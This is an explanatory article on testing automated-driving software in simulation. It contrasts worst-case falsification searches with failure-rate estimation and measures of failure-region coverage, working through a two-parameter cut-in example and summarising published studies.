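# Worst-case search and failure coverage in autonomous-driving safety tests

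## How driving software is tested by searching for failures

Scenario-based testing is a way to check whether automated driving software is safe. Engineers describe a type of traffic situation, such as another car changing lanes just ahead, and leave its details open. They run the software, called the *system under test*, through many versions of that situation, usually in a simulator, and look for versions that end in a crash or a near miss. There are too many versions to run them all, so a program picks which ones to try.

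The older way to test driving software is to put cars on the road, add up the miles and compare the crashes with those of human drivers. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on the search for dangerous situations and called mileage testing infeasible for this purpose, because the number of situations a car may meet is virtually infinite. Dangerous situations are rare, and testers can't produce them on demand on a public road. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, compare test settings by how much the tester controls. Public roads offer the least control. On a closed track, the tester can control the other vehicles. In a simulator, the tester can also control the map and the weather, and a crash hurts nobody.

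Mathematical proof would be better than any number of tests, but it is hard to scale to software of this size. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes methods that treat the system under test as a *black box*. The tester feeds in a situation and watches what the car does, without needing any knowledge of the code.

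Simulated tests now carry legal weight too. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and UN News (2026) reports that their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. These criteria matter because a simulator whose brakes work better than the real ones will miss some failures.

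### One cut-in with two parameters

A cut-in happens when a car from the next lane moves in ahead of the vehicle that the software drives. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, describe it with two numbers, both measured as the other car crosses the lane marking. The first is the gap between that car's rear bumper and the front bumper of the software-driven vehicle, which can be up to 90 m. The second is the difference between their speeds, which ranges from closing at 20 m/s to drawing apart at 10 m/s. Once it has crossed the marking, the other car holds its speed.

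A description like this one, which gives ranges instead of values, is a *logical scenario*. Choosing a value from each range, say a gap of 14 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, gives a *concrete test*, which a simulator can run. The set of all concrete tests is the *parameter space*, here a rectangle measuring 90 m by 30 m/s. The distinction between logical and concrete scenarios comes from Menzel and colleagues, and *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) still starts from their definitions. That paper also separates concrete scenarios that fix only the starting conditions, as this cut-in does, from those that fix every movement of the other road users.

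Each run produces a *score* that measures how safely the test went. For a cut-in, the natural score is the smallest gap between the two cars during the run, so lower is worse. A *failure threshold* determines which scores count as failures. Feng and colleagues count an accident when the gap drops below 1 m, and Tu, Suo and colleagues, in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the same figure for the smallest distance to any collision.

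Suppose, to have something to calculate with, that the system under test is very simple. It waits half a second after the cut-in and then brakes at 4 m/s² until the speeds match. With a gap *g* and a closing speed *c*, the car loses 0.5*c* metres while it waits and *c*²/8 metres while it brakes, so

score = *g* − 0.5*c* − *c*²/8.

With a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the score is 30 − 5 − 12.5 = 12.5 m, a comfortable pass. With a gap of 14 m and the same closing speed, the score is −3.5 m, which means the car needed 3.5 m more than it had. The test fails wherever *g* is smaller than 1 + 0.5*c* + *c*²/8. The points at which the software fails form its *failure region*. Here the region is a wedge covering about 17% of the rectangle, very thin where the speeds are equal and 61 m deep at the highest closing speed.

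We can now add a bug to the tracking code that delays braking by a second when the gap is between 62 and 64.7 m and the closing speed is between 18 and 19 m/s. Every test in that small patch fails, while the tests between the patch and the wedge pass. The failure region now has two separate parts, each with its own *failure mode*, or kind of failure. The car brakes too gently in the wedge and too late in the patch, so fixing one problem does not fix the other.

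Some of the failures that a search finds are not the software's fault. If a car cuts in 2 m ahead of the test vehicle while the gap is closing at 20 m/s, the test vehicle would need 25 m to avoid a collision, even braking at 8 m/s², about as hard as a car can manage on a dry road. Li and colleagues call the result of such a test a false rejection, and find that methods that search only for extreme situations produce many of them.

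The rectangle also treats all cut-ins as equally likely, but some are more common than others in real traffic. Feng and colleagues extracted 414,770 cut-ins from recordings of everyday driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan, to estimate the *exposure distribution*, which is how often each concrete test would come up on the road. The most frequent cut-in had a gap of 14 m and no speed difference. They divided the rectangle into cells of 2 m by 0.4 m/s, and every cell with a probability above one in a thousand had a gap of at least 6 m and a closing speed of at most 2.4 m/s. At 2.4 m/s, the invented software fails only when the gap is below 2.9 m. So the wedge fills a sixth of the parameter space but contains none of these common cases.

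The *failure rate* is the probability of failure when situations are drawn from the exposure distribution. It can be tiny even when the failure region is large, because the situations in that region may rarely occur. To express this rate, Feng and colleagues multiply each concrete test's chance of an accident by its chance of occurring, then add up the results for all the tests.

### Why nobody can test every combination

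Brute force works when a scenario has only two parameters. Feng and colleagues' grid has 3,420 cells, and a computer can run one test in each. But a realistic scenario has more than two parameters, and testing ten values for each of five parameters takes 10⁵ = 100,000 runs. At a minute per run, that is about 69 days on one machine for one logical scenario and one version of the software.

Ten values spread over a speed range of 30 m/s also lie more than 3 m/s apart, so the grid can easily miss the buggy patch in the example, which is only 1 m/s wide. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that a finer grid needs more test cases, while a coarser one covers less of the parameter space. Tu and colleagues faced this trade-off in practice. An earlier method had used a 33-by-33 grid for two parameters, or 1,089 cells. The same fineness in their own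 five-parameter scenarios would have meant 39 million cells. Their budget was 1,000 runs per scenario, not quite enough to test every combination of four values per parameter.

The number of possible tests is much larger when the other car can keep changing its behaviour. Feng and colleagues also studied 30 seconds of following a car that picks a new acceleration every second. This test has 33 parameters, which give about 10⁴⁹ combinations on their grid.

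PEGASUS, a German research project, made logical scenarios a standard alternative to distance-based testing, which is impractical. Logical scenarios break the problem into manageable pieces but don't specify which points inside each piece to run. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists a systematic way of judging coverage as an open challenge.

### Four things a tester may want to know

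The tester's goal determines which points to run. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, and a fourth comes from Tu and colleagues. In the table, *x* is a concrete test, *s*(*x*) its score, γ the failure threshold and *p*(*x*) the exposure distribution.

| Task | What the tester looks for | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | any *x* with *s*(*x*) < γ | Can the software fail? |
| Most-likely-failure analysis | among all *x* with *s*(*x*) < γ, the one with the highest *p*(*x*) | Which failure is the likeliest on the road? |
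| Failure probability estimation | the probability that *s*(*x*) < γ when *x* comes from *p* | How often will the software fail? |
| Mapping the failure region | the set of all *x* with *s*(*x*) < γ | Where does the software fail, and where is it safe? |

In the cut-in example, *falsification* ends with one failing run. A gap of 14 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s violates the safety requirement, which proves that the software is flawed. The search usually finds such a run by minimizing the score. The most likely failure is probably elsewhere, at a short gap and a small speed difference, because people seldom cut in on a car that is approaching fast. Estimating the failure probability gives one number for the whole scenario, which may be almost the same with or without the buggy patch because people rarely drive there. Only a map would show both the wedge and the patch.

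Tu and colleagues do not expect a limited number of runs to produce a perfect map, so they divide the parameter space into three parts: one where the software very probably passes, one where it very probably fails, and one where the tests so far are inconclusive. Measuring the quality of such a map, or of a collection of failures, is the separate problem of *failure coverage*.

The same test runs can serve several of these tasks. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents one algorithm that finds failures, identifies the most likely one and estimates the failure probability. Researchers disagree more about whether falsification can replace mapping. Corso and colleagues write that falsification is useful both for discovering unknown failure modes and for finding regions where the system operates safely.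 But Tu and colleagues argue that searching for adversarial examples (tests tuned to make the software fail) reveals failures without giving any understanding of how the software performs across the parameter space.

### Random testing as the baseline

The simplest way to choose tests is uniform random testing, in which every point of the parameter space is equally likely to be chosen and earlier results do not affect later choices. Because its behaviour is easy to predict, it serves as the baseline for judging more sophisticated methods.

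Take some part of the parameter space that covers a share *v* of its volume. A single uniform test misses that part with probability 1 − *v*. The tests are independent, so *N* of them all miss it with probability

(1 − *v*)^*N*.

The buggy patch measures 2.7 m by 1 m/s, which is 0.1% of the rectangle. After 1,000 uniform tests, the chance of having missed it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 tests, roughly 3/*v*, where *v* is the patch's share of the rectangle. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) gives the complementary chance, 1 − (1 − θ)^*n*, that *n* tests hit a failure region of share θ at least once. On average, the first hit takes 1/θ tests, here 1,000.

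Those same 1,000 tests would produce around 170 failures from the wedge, and more than a third of the time the tester would see only that one failure mode. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* points out that because failures cluster, a higher count of them does not imply more distinct ones. If the software had ten separate bugs, each with a patch of 0.1%, the tester should expect to miss three or four, and would find all ten in only about one of every hundred runs of 1,000 tests.

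The miss formula does not depend on the part's shape, its position or the number of parameters. Adding a parameter that has no effect on the outcome therefore doesn't make random testing worse, whereas it multiplies the number of tests a grid needs. But *v* tends to shrink when the added parameters do affect the outcome. A part that spans a tenth of each parameter's range has a share of 1% with two parameters, and 1,000 random tests are practically certain to hit it. With five parameters, its share is one in 100,000, and 1,000 random tests miss it 99% of the time.

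A tester can also draw test cases at random from the exposure distribution. The fraction of tests that fail is then a direct estimate of the failure rate, but most runs are harmless, everyday cut-ins. Feng and colleagues needed 96,300 such draws to estimate one simulated car's accident rate to within about 30%. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often and corrects for it afterwards, can reduce the number of draws needed.

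A search can beat random sampling only if it has some information about where the failures are. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* about critical cases that their existing library of tests had overlooked. Usually, some information is available. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, report that researchers in several areas of software independently found that inputs which cause failures tend to lie next to each other, in blocks or strips more often than as isolated points. Inputs close to a failed test are therefore more likely to fail, and those close to a passed test are less likely to. Scoring how close each test came to failure also helps, since a near miss suggests that a worse case may be nearby.

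A tester can use such clues in two ways, and must divide the available runs between them. *Exploitation* means testing near the worst results so far. *Exploration* means testing where little is known. After the failure at 14 m and 10 m/s, a tester who exploits would try a slightly shorter gap or a slightly higher closing speed, see the score fall, and continue deeper into the wedge. A tester who explores would try an empty corner of the rectangle, where the car would most likely pass, but would have a better chance of eventually finding the patch. A basic form of adaptive random testing is nearly pure exploration. It generates, say, ten random candidates and runs the one farthest from the tests already done. Most searches mix the two. Feng and colleagues suggest drawing about half of the opening runs in their adaptive cut-in tests from the situations that their library marks as critical,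 and the rest at random from all other situations.

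## Why the worst failure says little about overall safety

This example uses invented numbers to compare two versions of the same driving software. Version A fails in one region of the parameter space. That region has an exposure of 0.000001, meaning one in every million situations drawn from real traffic falls inside it. Version B fails in three separate regions.

| Failure region | Exposure | Worst impact |
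|---|---|---|
| Version A, only region | 0.000001 | 60 km/h |
| Version B, first region | 0.00005 | 25 km/h |
| Version B, second region | 0.00005 | 15 km/h |
| Version B, third region | 0.0001 | 10 km/h |

Version B crashes in one situation out of 5,000 (a combined exposure of 0.0002) and version A in one out of a million, so B crashes 200 times as often. A worst-case search can still make A look more dangerous. Suppose a tester scores each crash by its impact speed with a minus sign, so that lower is worse, and searches for the lowest score. The search returns −60 for A and −25 for B.

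Researchers who test control systems of all kinds and researchers who study rare events have both run into this problem. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues, 2017) describes worst-case search and coverage as complementary, since one looks for the worst behaviour and the other tries to cover many behaviours. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) states that "it is unreasonable to ask that the policy be safe under all scenarios", because other drivers can crash into any car. It proposes estimating the probability of an accident in normal traffic instead.

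Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) write in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that finding a one-off adversarial situation amounts to "finding a minimum in the landscape ...". Estimating risk requires knowing the whole area of that landscape where performance is below an acceptable level.

### The lowest score and the failure rate

A worst-case search looks for the smallest value of *s*(*x*), while the failure rate depends on every *x* that scores below γ. Suppose the lowest score is −60. Changing the other scores doesn't affect the minimum as long as none drops below −60, but it could move the failure rate almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

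In the cut-in example, the lowest score in the rectangle is −60 m, at a gap of zero and a closing speed of 20 m/s. Fixing the buggy patch does not change that minimum, because the worst score inside the patch is only about −12 m. A failure on that worst test is also a false rejection, because the bumpers already touch when the test begins.

*Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) ranks failures by score, with a lower score marking a more dangerous failure. This is a sensible way to compare two crashes, but it doesn't work for comparing two versions of the software, because the danger on the road also depends on how often each crash would happen.

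A low score still sets a minimum size for the failure region around it, provided the tester knows how steeply scores can change. If the score can change by at most *L* per unit of distance, then every test within (γ − *s*)/*L* of a test with a failing score *s* also fails. In the cut-in example, one more metre of gap raises the score by one metre. The test at 14 m and 10 m/s scored −3.5 m against a threshold of 1 m, so at that closing speed the software must fail at every gap below 18.5 m. The score gives no information about other regions, or about how often people drive in this one.

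### Counting failures among searched tests

The share of search runs that end in failure is not a reliable estimate of a version's failure rate. Suppose the search spends 600 of its 1,000 runs inside version A's failure region, and 300 of 1,000 inside version B's failure regions. Counting gives failure rates of 60% for A and 30% for B, but the true rates are 0.0001% and 0.02%. The count overstates A's rate by a factor of 600,000 and B's by a factor of 1,500, and it wrongly ranks B as the safer version.

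The search picked those tests because they were likely to fail. If tests are drawn from a distribution *q*, the share that fails estimates the probability of failure under *q*, which may be very different from the distribution *p* of situations in real traffic. Corso and colleagues give the standard correction, which multiplies each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) before averaging over all the tests. For version A, *q* puts 60% of the tests in a region that contains 0.0001% of real traffic situations. If the search samples situations within that region in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, each failure has a weight of 1/600,000. Adding the weights of the 600 failures and dividing by the 1,000 tests gives 0.000001, the correct probability of failure in real traffic.

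Reweighting works only if the tester knows *q* and *q* gives every possible failure some chance of selection. An ordinary optimiser usually meets neither condition. It picks each test by applying a rule to the earlier results, so at any given moment most points have no chance of being next, and reweighting cannot make up for tests that the search could never have run.

Failure counts from real tools also include many false rejections. In analyses that Li and colleagues collected, other vehicles caused 151 of the 192 accidents produced by a search tool called AV-Fuzzer. Other vehicles also caused all 1,109 accidents produced by a method that placed them at random and drove them at constant speed. Li and colleagues also criticise the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software in simulation, for adding up failures from easy, hard and impossible tests without an explanation of how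 the mix relates to real roads.

### Ten searches, one failure mode

Repeating the search from new starting points can still miss failure regions, because a search that moves towards lower scores can reach the same region from many starting points. Suppose that 90% of starting points in version B lead to the 25 km/h region, 8% to the 15 km/h region and 2% to the 10 km/h region. The probability that ten independent searches all end in the 25 km/h region is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In that case, the tester has found ten failures of one kind and missed regions that account for three quarters of B's failure rate.

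The share of starting points that lead a search to a failure region need not be related to how often vehicles encounter that region on the road. In this example, the most common failure on the road is the hardest for the search to find.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles*, saw a similar pattern in a simulated highway merge. They ran 10,000 random tests to establish that one merging algorithm had three disconnected failure regions. Each search method was given 400 tests. Simulated annealing, a random walk that favours lower scores, found one of these regions and concentrated many of its tests around a single minimum. A method that modelled the score and set aside some tests for poorly known areas found all three.

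Wang and colleagues also measured how much space lay within a short distance of the failures each method found. Simulated annealing reached 22% of the figure for the 10,000 random tests, the modelling method reached 69%, and 400 uniform random tests reached 17%. The 400 tests also found just one region. Simulated annealing beat uniform testing in all three pairings of merging algorithm and opposing driver they tried, so a search can be repetitive and still be better than random testing with the same number of tests. However, the researchers don't report any spread over repeated runs, which makes the small gap between 22% and 17% hard to interpret.

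Li and colleagues cite another case of repetition, from an analysis of DoppelTest, a tool that puts several copies of the autopilot under test in each scene. Of its 330 scenarios, 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those 52 were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that should not have affected the driving.

Adimoolam and colleagues point out that optimisers may also spend much of their time near a low score that isn't a failure. Their algorithm splits the search space into regions by score, samples more where scores are low or tests are few, and then starts local searches from the lowest-scoring points. On a difficult requirement in a powertrain-control benchmark, this exploration helped with falsification itself. The algorithm found a violation from every random seed they tried, which neither an evolutionary search on its own nor pseudo-random sampling did.

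Worst-case search can still find much of the failure region. Tu and colleagues tried three worst-case formulas in GUARD, their method for mapping the boundary between passing and failing. These recovered 49% to 52% of the failure region, compared with 59% for GUARD's usual formula. Tu and colleagues suspect that the failure regions were so small that even the worst failures lay close to the boundary. GUARD also begins with 200 tests spread across the areas where its model is least certain, which may have kept the worst-case formulas from getting stuck.

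### A search that finds nothing

Adimoolam and colleagues write that when black-box testing finds no bugs in a system, "we cannot draw any conclusion about its correctness". Ghosh and colleagues make a similar point about random sampling.

If the software passes 1,000 tests in situations drawn at random from the exposure distribution, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. A thousand passes from a worst-case search don't support that conclusion, because the search doesn't sample situations that way.

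Suppose a search runs 50 uniform random tests, then runs 950 more near the lowest score found so far. If a failure region elsewhere fills 1% of the parameter space, the search misses it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If all 1,000 tests had been random, the chance of missing it would have been 0.004%. In either case, if no test failed, the tester could accurately report 1,000 passes.

Engineers who test hardware and real-time software often justify worst-case testing by assuming that a system that passes a hard test will pass all the easier ones, so those can be skipped. This holds for the cut-in software without its bug. If it passes at one gap, it passes at every longer gap with the same closing speed. With the bug, it passes at 60 m and 18.5 m/s but fails at 63 m and the same speed.

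Li and colleagues checked whether an autopilot that passes a hard test also passes easier ones. They tested eight open autopilots at merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. They used the car's ability to accelerate and brake to work out the hardest situation it could still get through safely, with another vehicle approaching at the speed limit and a stationary one ahead. They then made the test easier by moving the other vehicles farther away. Five of the eight autopilots passed a harder test and then failed an easier one. Apollo did so in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. The other four, all end-to-end AI systems, did so in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the scenario types affected. Li and colleagues also cite tests in which merely rotating the scene on the map turned a pass into a failure.

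Those percentages are shares of test cases, so they don't show how often the problem would occur on the road. The same experiment also offers some support for worst-case testing, because the most frequent failures were near the limit, where the car had only just enough time to go first. Every autopilot had some of these failures, and one had them in 71.5% of its tests at intersections with yield signs. Li and colleagues add that for an autopilot that behaves consistently, a few tests around the hardest passable case would cover the whole range.

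### Repairing the worst failure

Suppose the developers of version B fix the region with the 25 km/h crash. This prevents 50 crashes per million situations and lowers the failure rate from 0.0002 to 0.00015, which is still 150 times version A's rate. Fixing the region with the 10 km/h crash instead would prevent 100 crashes per million situations and halve B's original rate. Fixing version A's only failure region would prevent one crash per million situations, although that crash is the most violent of all.

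Norden and colleagues criticize falsification in general because it doesn't account for how likely each failure is. They say it often returns collections of "exotic adversarial scenarios" that don't help developers decide what to fix first. O'Kelly and colleagues rank the dangerous situations they find by their likelihood in normal traffic.

But a 60 km/h crash is worse than a 10 km/h crash, and a plain failure rate treats them as equal. Li and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to give each type of failure a weight for its severity and add up the weighted rates:

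weighted risk = Σ exposure × severity weight.

The table below compares the two versions under four choices of weight. It treats every crash in a region as if it happened at that region's worst speed. The weights are assumptions, and a real comparison would need data on injuries at each speed.

| Weight of a crash | B's risk as a multiple of A's | The same, after fixing B's 25 km/h region |
|---|---|---|
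| Equal for all crashes | 200 | 150 |
| Speed squared | 14.6 | 5.9 |
| Speed to the fourth power | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| Speed to the fifth power | 0.69 | 0.06 |

If each crash is weighted by the square of its speed, which is proportional to the energy of the impact, B is still far worse. A becomes worse when the exponent reaches about 4.6. A is also worse if the tester counts only crashes above 30 km/h, because B's risk is then zero. If all of B's crashes happened at 25 km/h, A would be worse only if one crash at 60 km/h counted for more than 200 crashes at 25 km/h.

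The value of the repair also depends on the weights. If crashes are weighted by the fourth power of speed, B's 25 km/h region accounts for 85% of its weighted risk, and fixing it makes B safer than A. The worst-case search would then have led the developers to the right repair. Fixing the worst failure therefore barely changes the risk when mild crashes are much more common than severe ones and the weights don't rise too steeply with speed.

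### What falsification is good for

If a manufacturer claims that its software never causes a crash in a certain kind of cut-in, one fair counterexample disproves the claim, even if nobody knows how common that cut-in is. This is an advantage because the exposure distribution is often uncertain. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a failure rate is meaningful only to the extent that testers can estimate normal traffic, whereas a counterexample remains valid even if the traffic data later turn out to be wrong.

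A single failure refutes a claim of perfect safety, and finding one can also take far fewer simulations than estimating a failure rate. Norden and colleagues give the number of random draws needed to estimate a failure rate *p* to within a relative error ε as roughly (1 − *p*)/(*p*ε²). For an error of 10%, that is about 500,000 simulations for version B and 100 million for version A, though better sampling methods need fewer.

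Developers also need examples of failures. A failure rate of 0.0002 doesn't show them which line of code to change, whereas they can replay and analyze a recording of a crash. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), at the robotaxi company Waymo, make this point in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*. They consider a rate insufficient on its own and want examples of failures that are both likely and new, since someone is usually already working on the known ones. Their sampling method aims to provide both these examples and a rate.

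Once a search has found a hard case, developers can rerun it on every new version. This regression testing catches old bugs that come back, but the set of cases must keep growing. Norden and colleagues warn that developers who test against a fixed set of scenarios will overfit to it and become falsely confident.

The value of a first counterexample depends on what people believed before it was found. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) note in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that in settings like city driving "the mere existence of failures is trivial to demonstrate". Finding one more failure there refutes the claim that the system never fails, which few people would make, though it may still help whoever has to fix the failure.

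### When an optimiser can show that software is safe

There is one case in which a search for the worst failure can validate the software. Ghosh and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a common type of *surrogate model*. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of tests not yet run, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. For a test *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the predicted score and σ(*x*) its standard deviation. The *lower confidence bound* is

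*m*(*x*) − √β · σ(*x*),

where β sets how cautious the bound is. The search always runs the test with the lowest bound, then updates the model. A formula that picks the next test in this way is an *acquisition function*.

If √β = 3 and the model predicts a score of 12 m with a standard deviation of 2 m at one cut-in, the lower bound is 6 m. At another cut-in, it predicts 20 m with a standard deviation of 8 m, so the lower bound is −4 m. The search tests the second cut-in first, even though its predicted score is safer, because that prediction is less certain. The search for the minimum therefore includes some exploration.

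As tests accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the bounds rise. If the lowest bound anywhere in the parameter space rises above the failure threshold of 1 m, the tester can conclude, with the confidence that β provides, that the software passes everywhere. The search can support this conclusion because whether the software ever fails depends only on its lowest score, which the search estimates.

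The conclusion depends on the model being right about how smoothly the score varies. When a safety rule combines several requirements, the overall score is often the smallest of several scores, and it has a kink wherever a different one becomes the smallest. Ghosh and colleagues handle these kinks by fitting one model to each requirement and then combining the lower bounds. A sudden jump caused by a bug is harder to handle. At the edge of the buggy patch in the cut-in example, the score drops by 18 to 19 m. A model fitted only to the smooth surroundings might predict a pass by a wide margin with little uncertainty, and the tester would certify software that fails.

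The method also can no longer prove safety once the software fails a test. After a test scores −3.5 m, the bound at that point can't rise back above the threshold, so the lowest bound overall can't either. If the tester continues the search, it tests the point with the lowest bound next. In the cut-in example, some bounds in the wedge are near −60 m, while around the patch the model might predict 8 m with a bound of −10 m. That bound leaves open whether the software passes around the patch, but the search will keep testing in the wedge for a long time. Tu and colleagues accept that the approach of Ghosh and colleagues covers the parameter space, but only when the vehicle is perfect.

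## Defining a failure and measuring how much of the failure region was found

Suppose a search of the cut-in example returns 300 failures. To measure *failure coverage*, which is how much of the failure region these failures represent, the tester has to compare them with the whole region. The size and shape of that region depend on choices the tester made before the first run, such as which parameters to vary, which score to use and where to set the failure threshold.

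### Parameters, ranges and scaling

Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, tested the driving software Apollo on a straight road behind a car that slows down. The tests varied the speeds of both cars, the gap between them and the other car's deceleration. Zhou took the ranges from reconstructions of real crashes in China and removed the outliers. This left gaps of 13.5 to 32.5 m and an average deceleration of at most 1.85 m/s², which is gentle braking. Even a search that found every failure in this space could miss all those that happen when the car ahead brakes hard.

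The parameters have different units, so a tester who wants to know how far apart two tests are must put them on a common scale. Wang and colleagues rescale each range to run from 0 to 1:

*u* = (*x* − min) / (max − min).

In the cut-in example, a scaled distance of 0.05 means 4.5 m of gap or 1.5 m/s of closing speed. If the tester raises the longest gap from 90 to 180 m, 0.05 means 9 m of gap. The wedge's share of the parameter space also falls from 17% to under 9%, although the software hasn't changed.

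Scaling doesn't help when neighbouring values are unrelated. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) varies a highway scenario partly through a seed from 0 to 99 that determines how the other vehicles behave. Seeds 10 and 11 don't necessarily produce more similar traffic than seeds 10 and 90, but the first pair would be much closer under a distance between inputs. Wang and colleagues have a similar problem with their three types of opposing driver, so they measure distances only between tests that use the same type.

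### Choosing a score and a threshold

The smallest distance between the cars is one possible score. Another is *time to collision*, how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Testers can also score a crash by its impact speed, which reflects how severe it is. However, every test without a crash then gets the same score, so the search can't distinguish a near miss from an easy pass.

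Distance and time to collision can give different results for the same test. In a cut-in with a gap of 25 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the invented software from the earlier example stops closing the gap at 7.5 m, far above the failure threshold of 1 m. But the time to collision drops to 1.9 seconds during braking, and Zhou counts any test that reaches 2 seconds or less as safety-critical. Conversely, two cars that travel 0.9 m apart at exactly the same speed fail on distance, but their time to collision is infinite.

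*SimFusion* defines failure differently for each scenario. A test with a crossing pedestrian fails if the car comes within 1 m while still moving. A cut-in test fails if the time to collision drops below half a second. The highway test fails if the car comes within 0.5 m of another vehicle or ends up more than 2 m from its goal. Under this rule, a car that safely abandons a lane change also fails, so the failure coverage for that scenario doesn't measure safety alone.

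For a given score, the threshold determines how large the failure region is and how many parts it has. In the cut-in example, tests in the buggy patch score between about −12 and −3 m, while tests just around it would score between 7 and 15 m. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold.

| Failure threshold | Share of the parameter space that fails | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| −12 m | 9% | 1 (the wedge) |
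| 1 m | 17% | 2 (the wedge and the patch) |
| 10 m | 27% | 1 (the patch has merged with the wedge) |

A threshold of −12 m counts only crashes in which the car needed over 12 m more than it had. The patch disappears at this threshold because none of its crashes are that severe. At 10 m, the wedge is large enough to touch the patch. A tester who counted separate parts of the failure region would therefore find the tracking bug only at the middle threshold.

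Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, show how much the threshold matters in an industrial system. They tested automated valet parking with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle, running 15,625 evenly spaced tests and applying three definitions of failure. Under the loosest definition, 558 tests failed. When they counted a failure only if the car was closer to the pedestrian and moving faster, 90 tests failed. When they tightened the distance again, 62 failed. The failure region shrank from 3.6% of the parameter space to 0.4% with the same software.

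The simulator also affects which tests fail. *SimFusion* runs scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. Across 592 scenarios, the two gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of cases for one driving system and 62.3% for another, so *SimFusion* counts a failure only if the detailed simulator confirms it. Randomness within a simulator can also change the result. Zhou's simulation draws a new deceleration for the lead car at every step, so the same four parameter values can pass in one run and fail in the next. The tester then needs a rule for which points belong to the failure region, such as those that fail in more than half of their repeats.

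### Excluding collisions that no driver could avoid

Testers must also decide whether unavoidable collisions count as failures. In the cut-in example, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² without any delay needs *c*²/16 metres to avoid hitting the other car. Cut-ins with a shorter gap fill 6% of the rectangle, and removing them shrinks the failure region from 17% to 11%. If the tester allows the driver half a second to react, the unavoidable collisions fill 10% of the rectangle and the failure region shrinks to 7%. The buggy patch stays in the failure region in both cases, because a careful driver could easily have stopped in time.

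This calculation considers only braking. A real driver might swerve, or slow down early on seeing the other car drift towards the line, so some of the excluded collisions may have been avoidable. Calò and colleagues, whose work Zhou describes, test for this by finding a crash and then searching for a way to avoid it. Recent tools also check whether each failure is fair. *Dynasto* (2026), which searches over both the starting conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles, counts only valid failures. *WM-Cov* (2026), which evaluates test sets from simulators that learn to imitate traffic, records each test's validity as one of its categories.

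### The volume around the failures found

Wang and colleagues measure coverage by drawing a ball of radius ρ around every failing test and computing how much of the parameter space the balls fill together. They call this *failure mode coverage*:

*M* = volume of the union of the balls *B*(*x*, ρ) over all tests *x* with *s*(*x*) < γ.

Overlapping balls count only once, so a tester gains little by repeating almost the same failure.

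For example, a test might have one parameter, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the software might fail when that parameter is between 0.10 and 0.20 or between 0.70 and 0.90. Search 1 finds four failures, at 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80. Search 2 finds three, at 0.15, 0.75 and 0.85. In one dimension, the ball around each failure is an interval that extends ρ to either side. With ρ = 0.05, search 1's intervals cover 0.69 to 0.85, a length of 0.16. Search 2's intervals cover 0.10 to 0.20 and 0.70 to 0.90, a total length of 0.30. Search 2 therefore has almost twice the coverage of search 1, although it found one fewer failure.

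Testers can compute this measure without knowing where the other failures are, which makes it practical for a new system. But they need that knowledge to turn it into a percentage, and the result depends on ρ. The last column of the table gives the value for a search that has tested every failing point. The intervals stop at 0 and 1.

| ρ | Search 1 | Search 2 | Every failing point tested |
|---|---|---|---|
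| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Below ρ = 0.015, search 1 scores higher because it found more failures and the intervals are too short to overlap. At ρ = 0.20, search 2 scores 0.80 even though only 0.30 of the range fails. Intervals around failures near an edge of the failure region also extend into the passing area. This is why the highest possible value at ρ = 0.05 is 0.50, and why search 2 reaches only 60% of that value although its intervals contain every failing point.

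Wang and colleagues used ρ = 0.05. Their large random samples scored from 0.007 to 0.13, depending on the merging algorithm and the opposing driver, so a raw value of 0.005 could be poor for one system and good for another.

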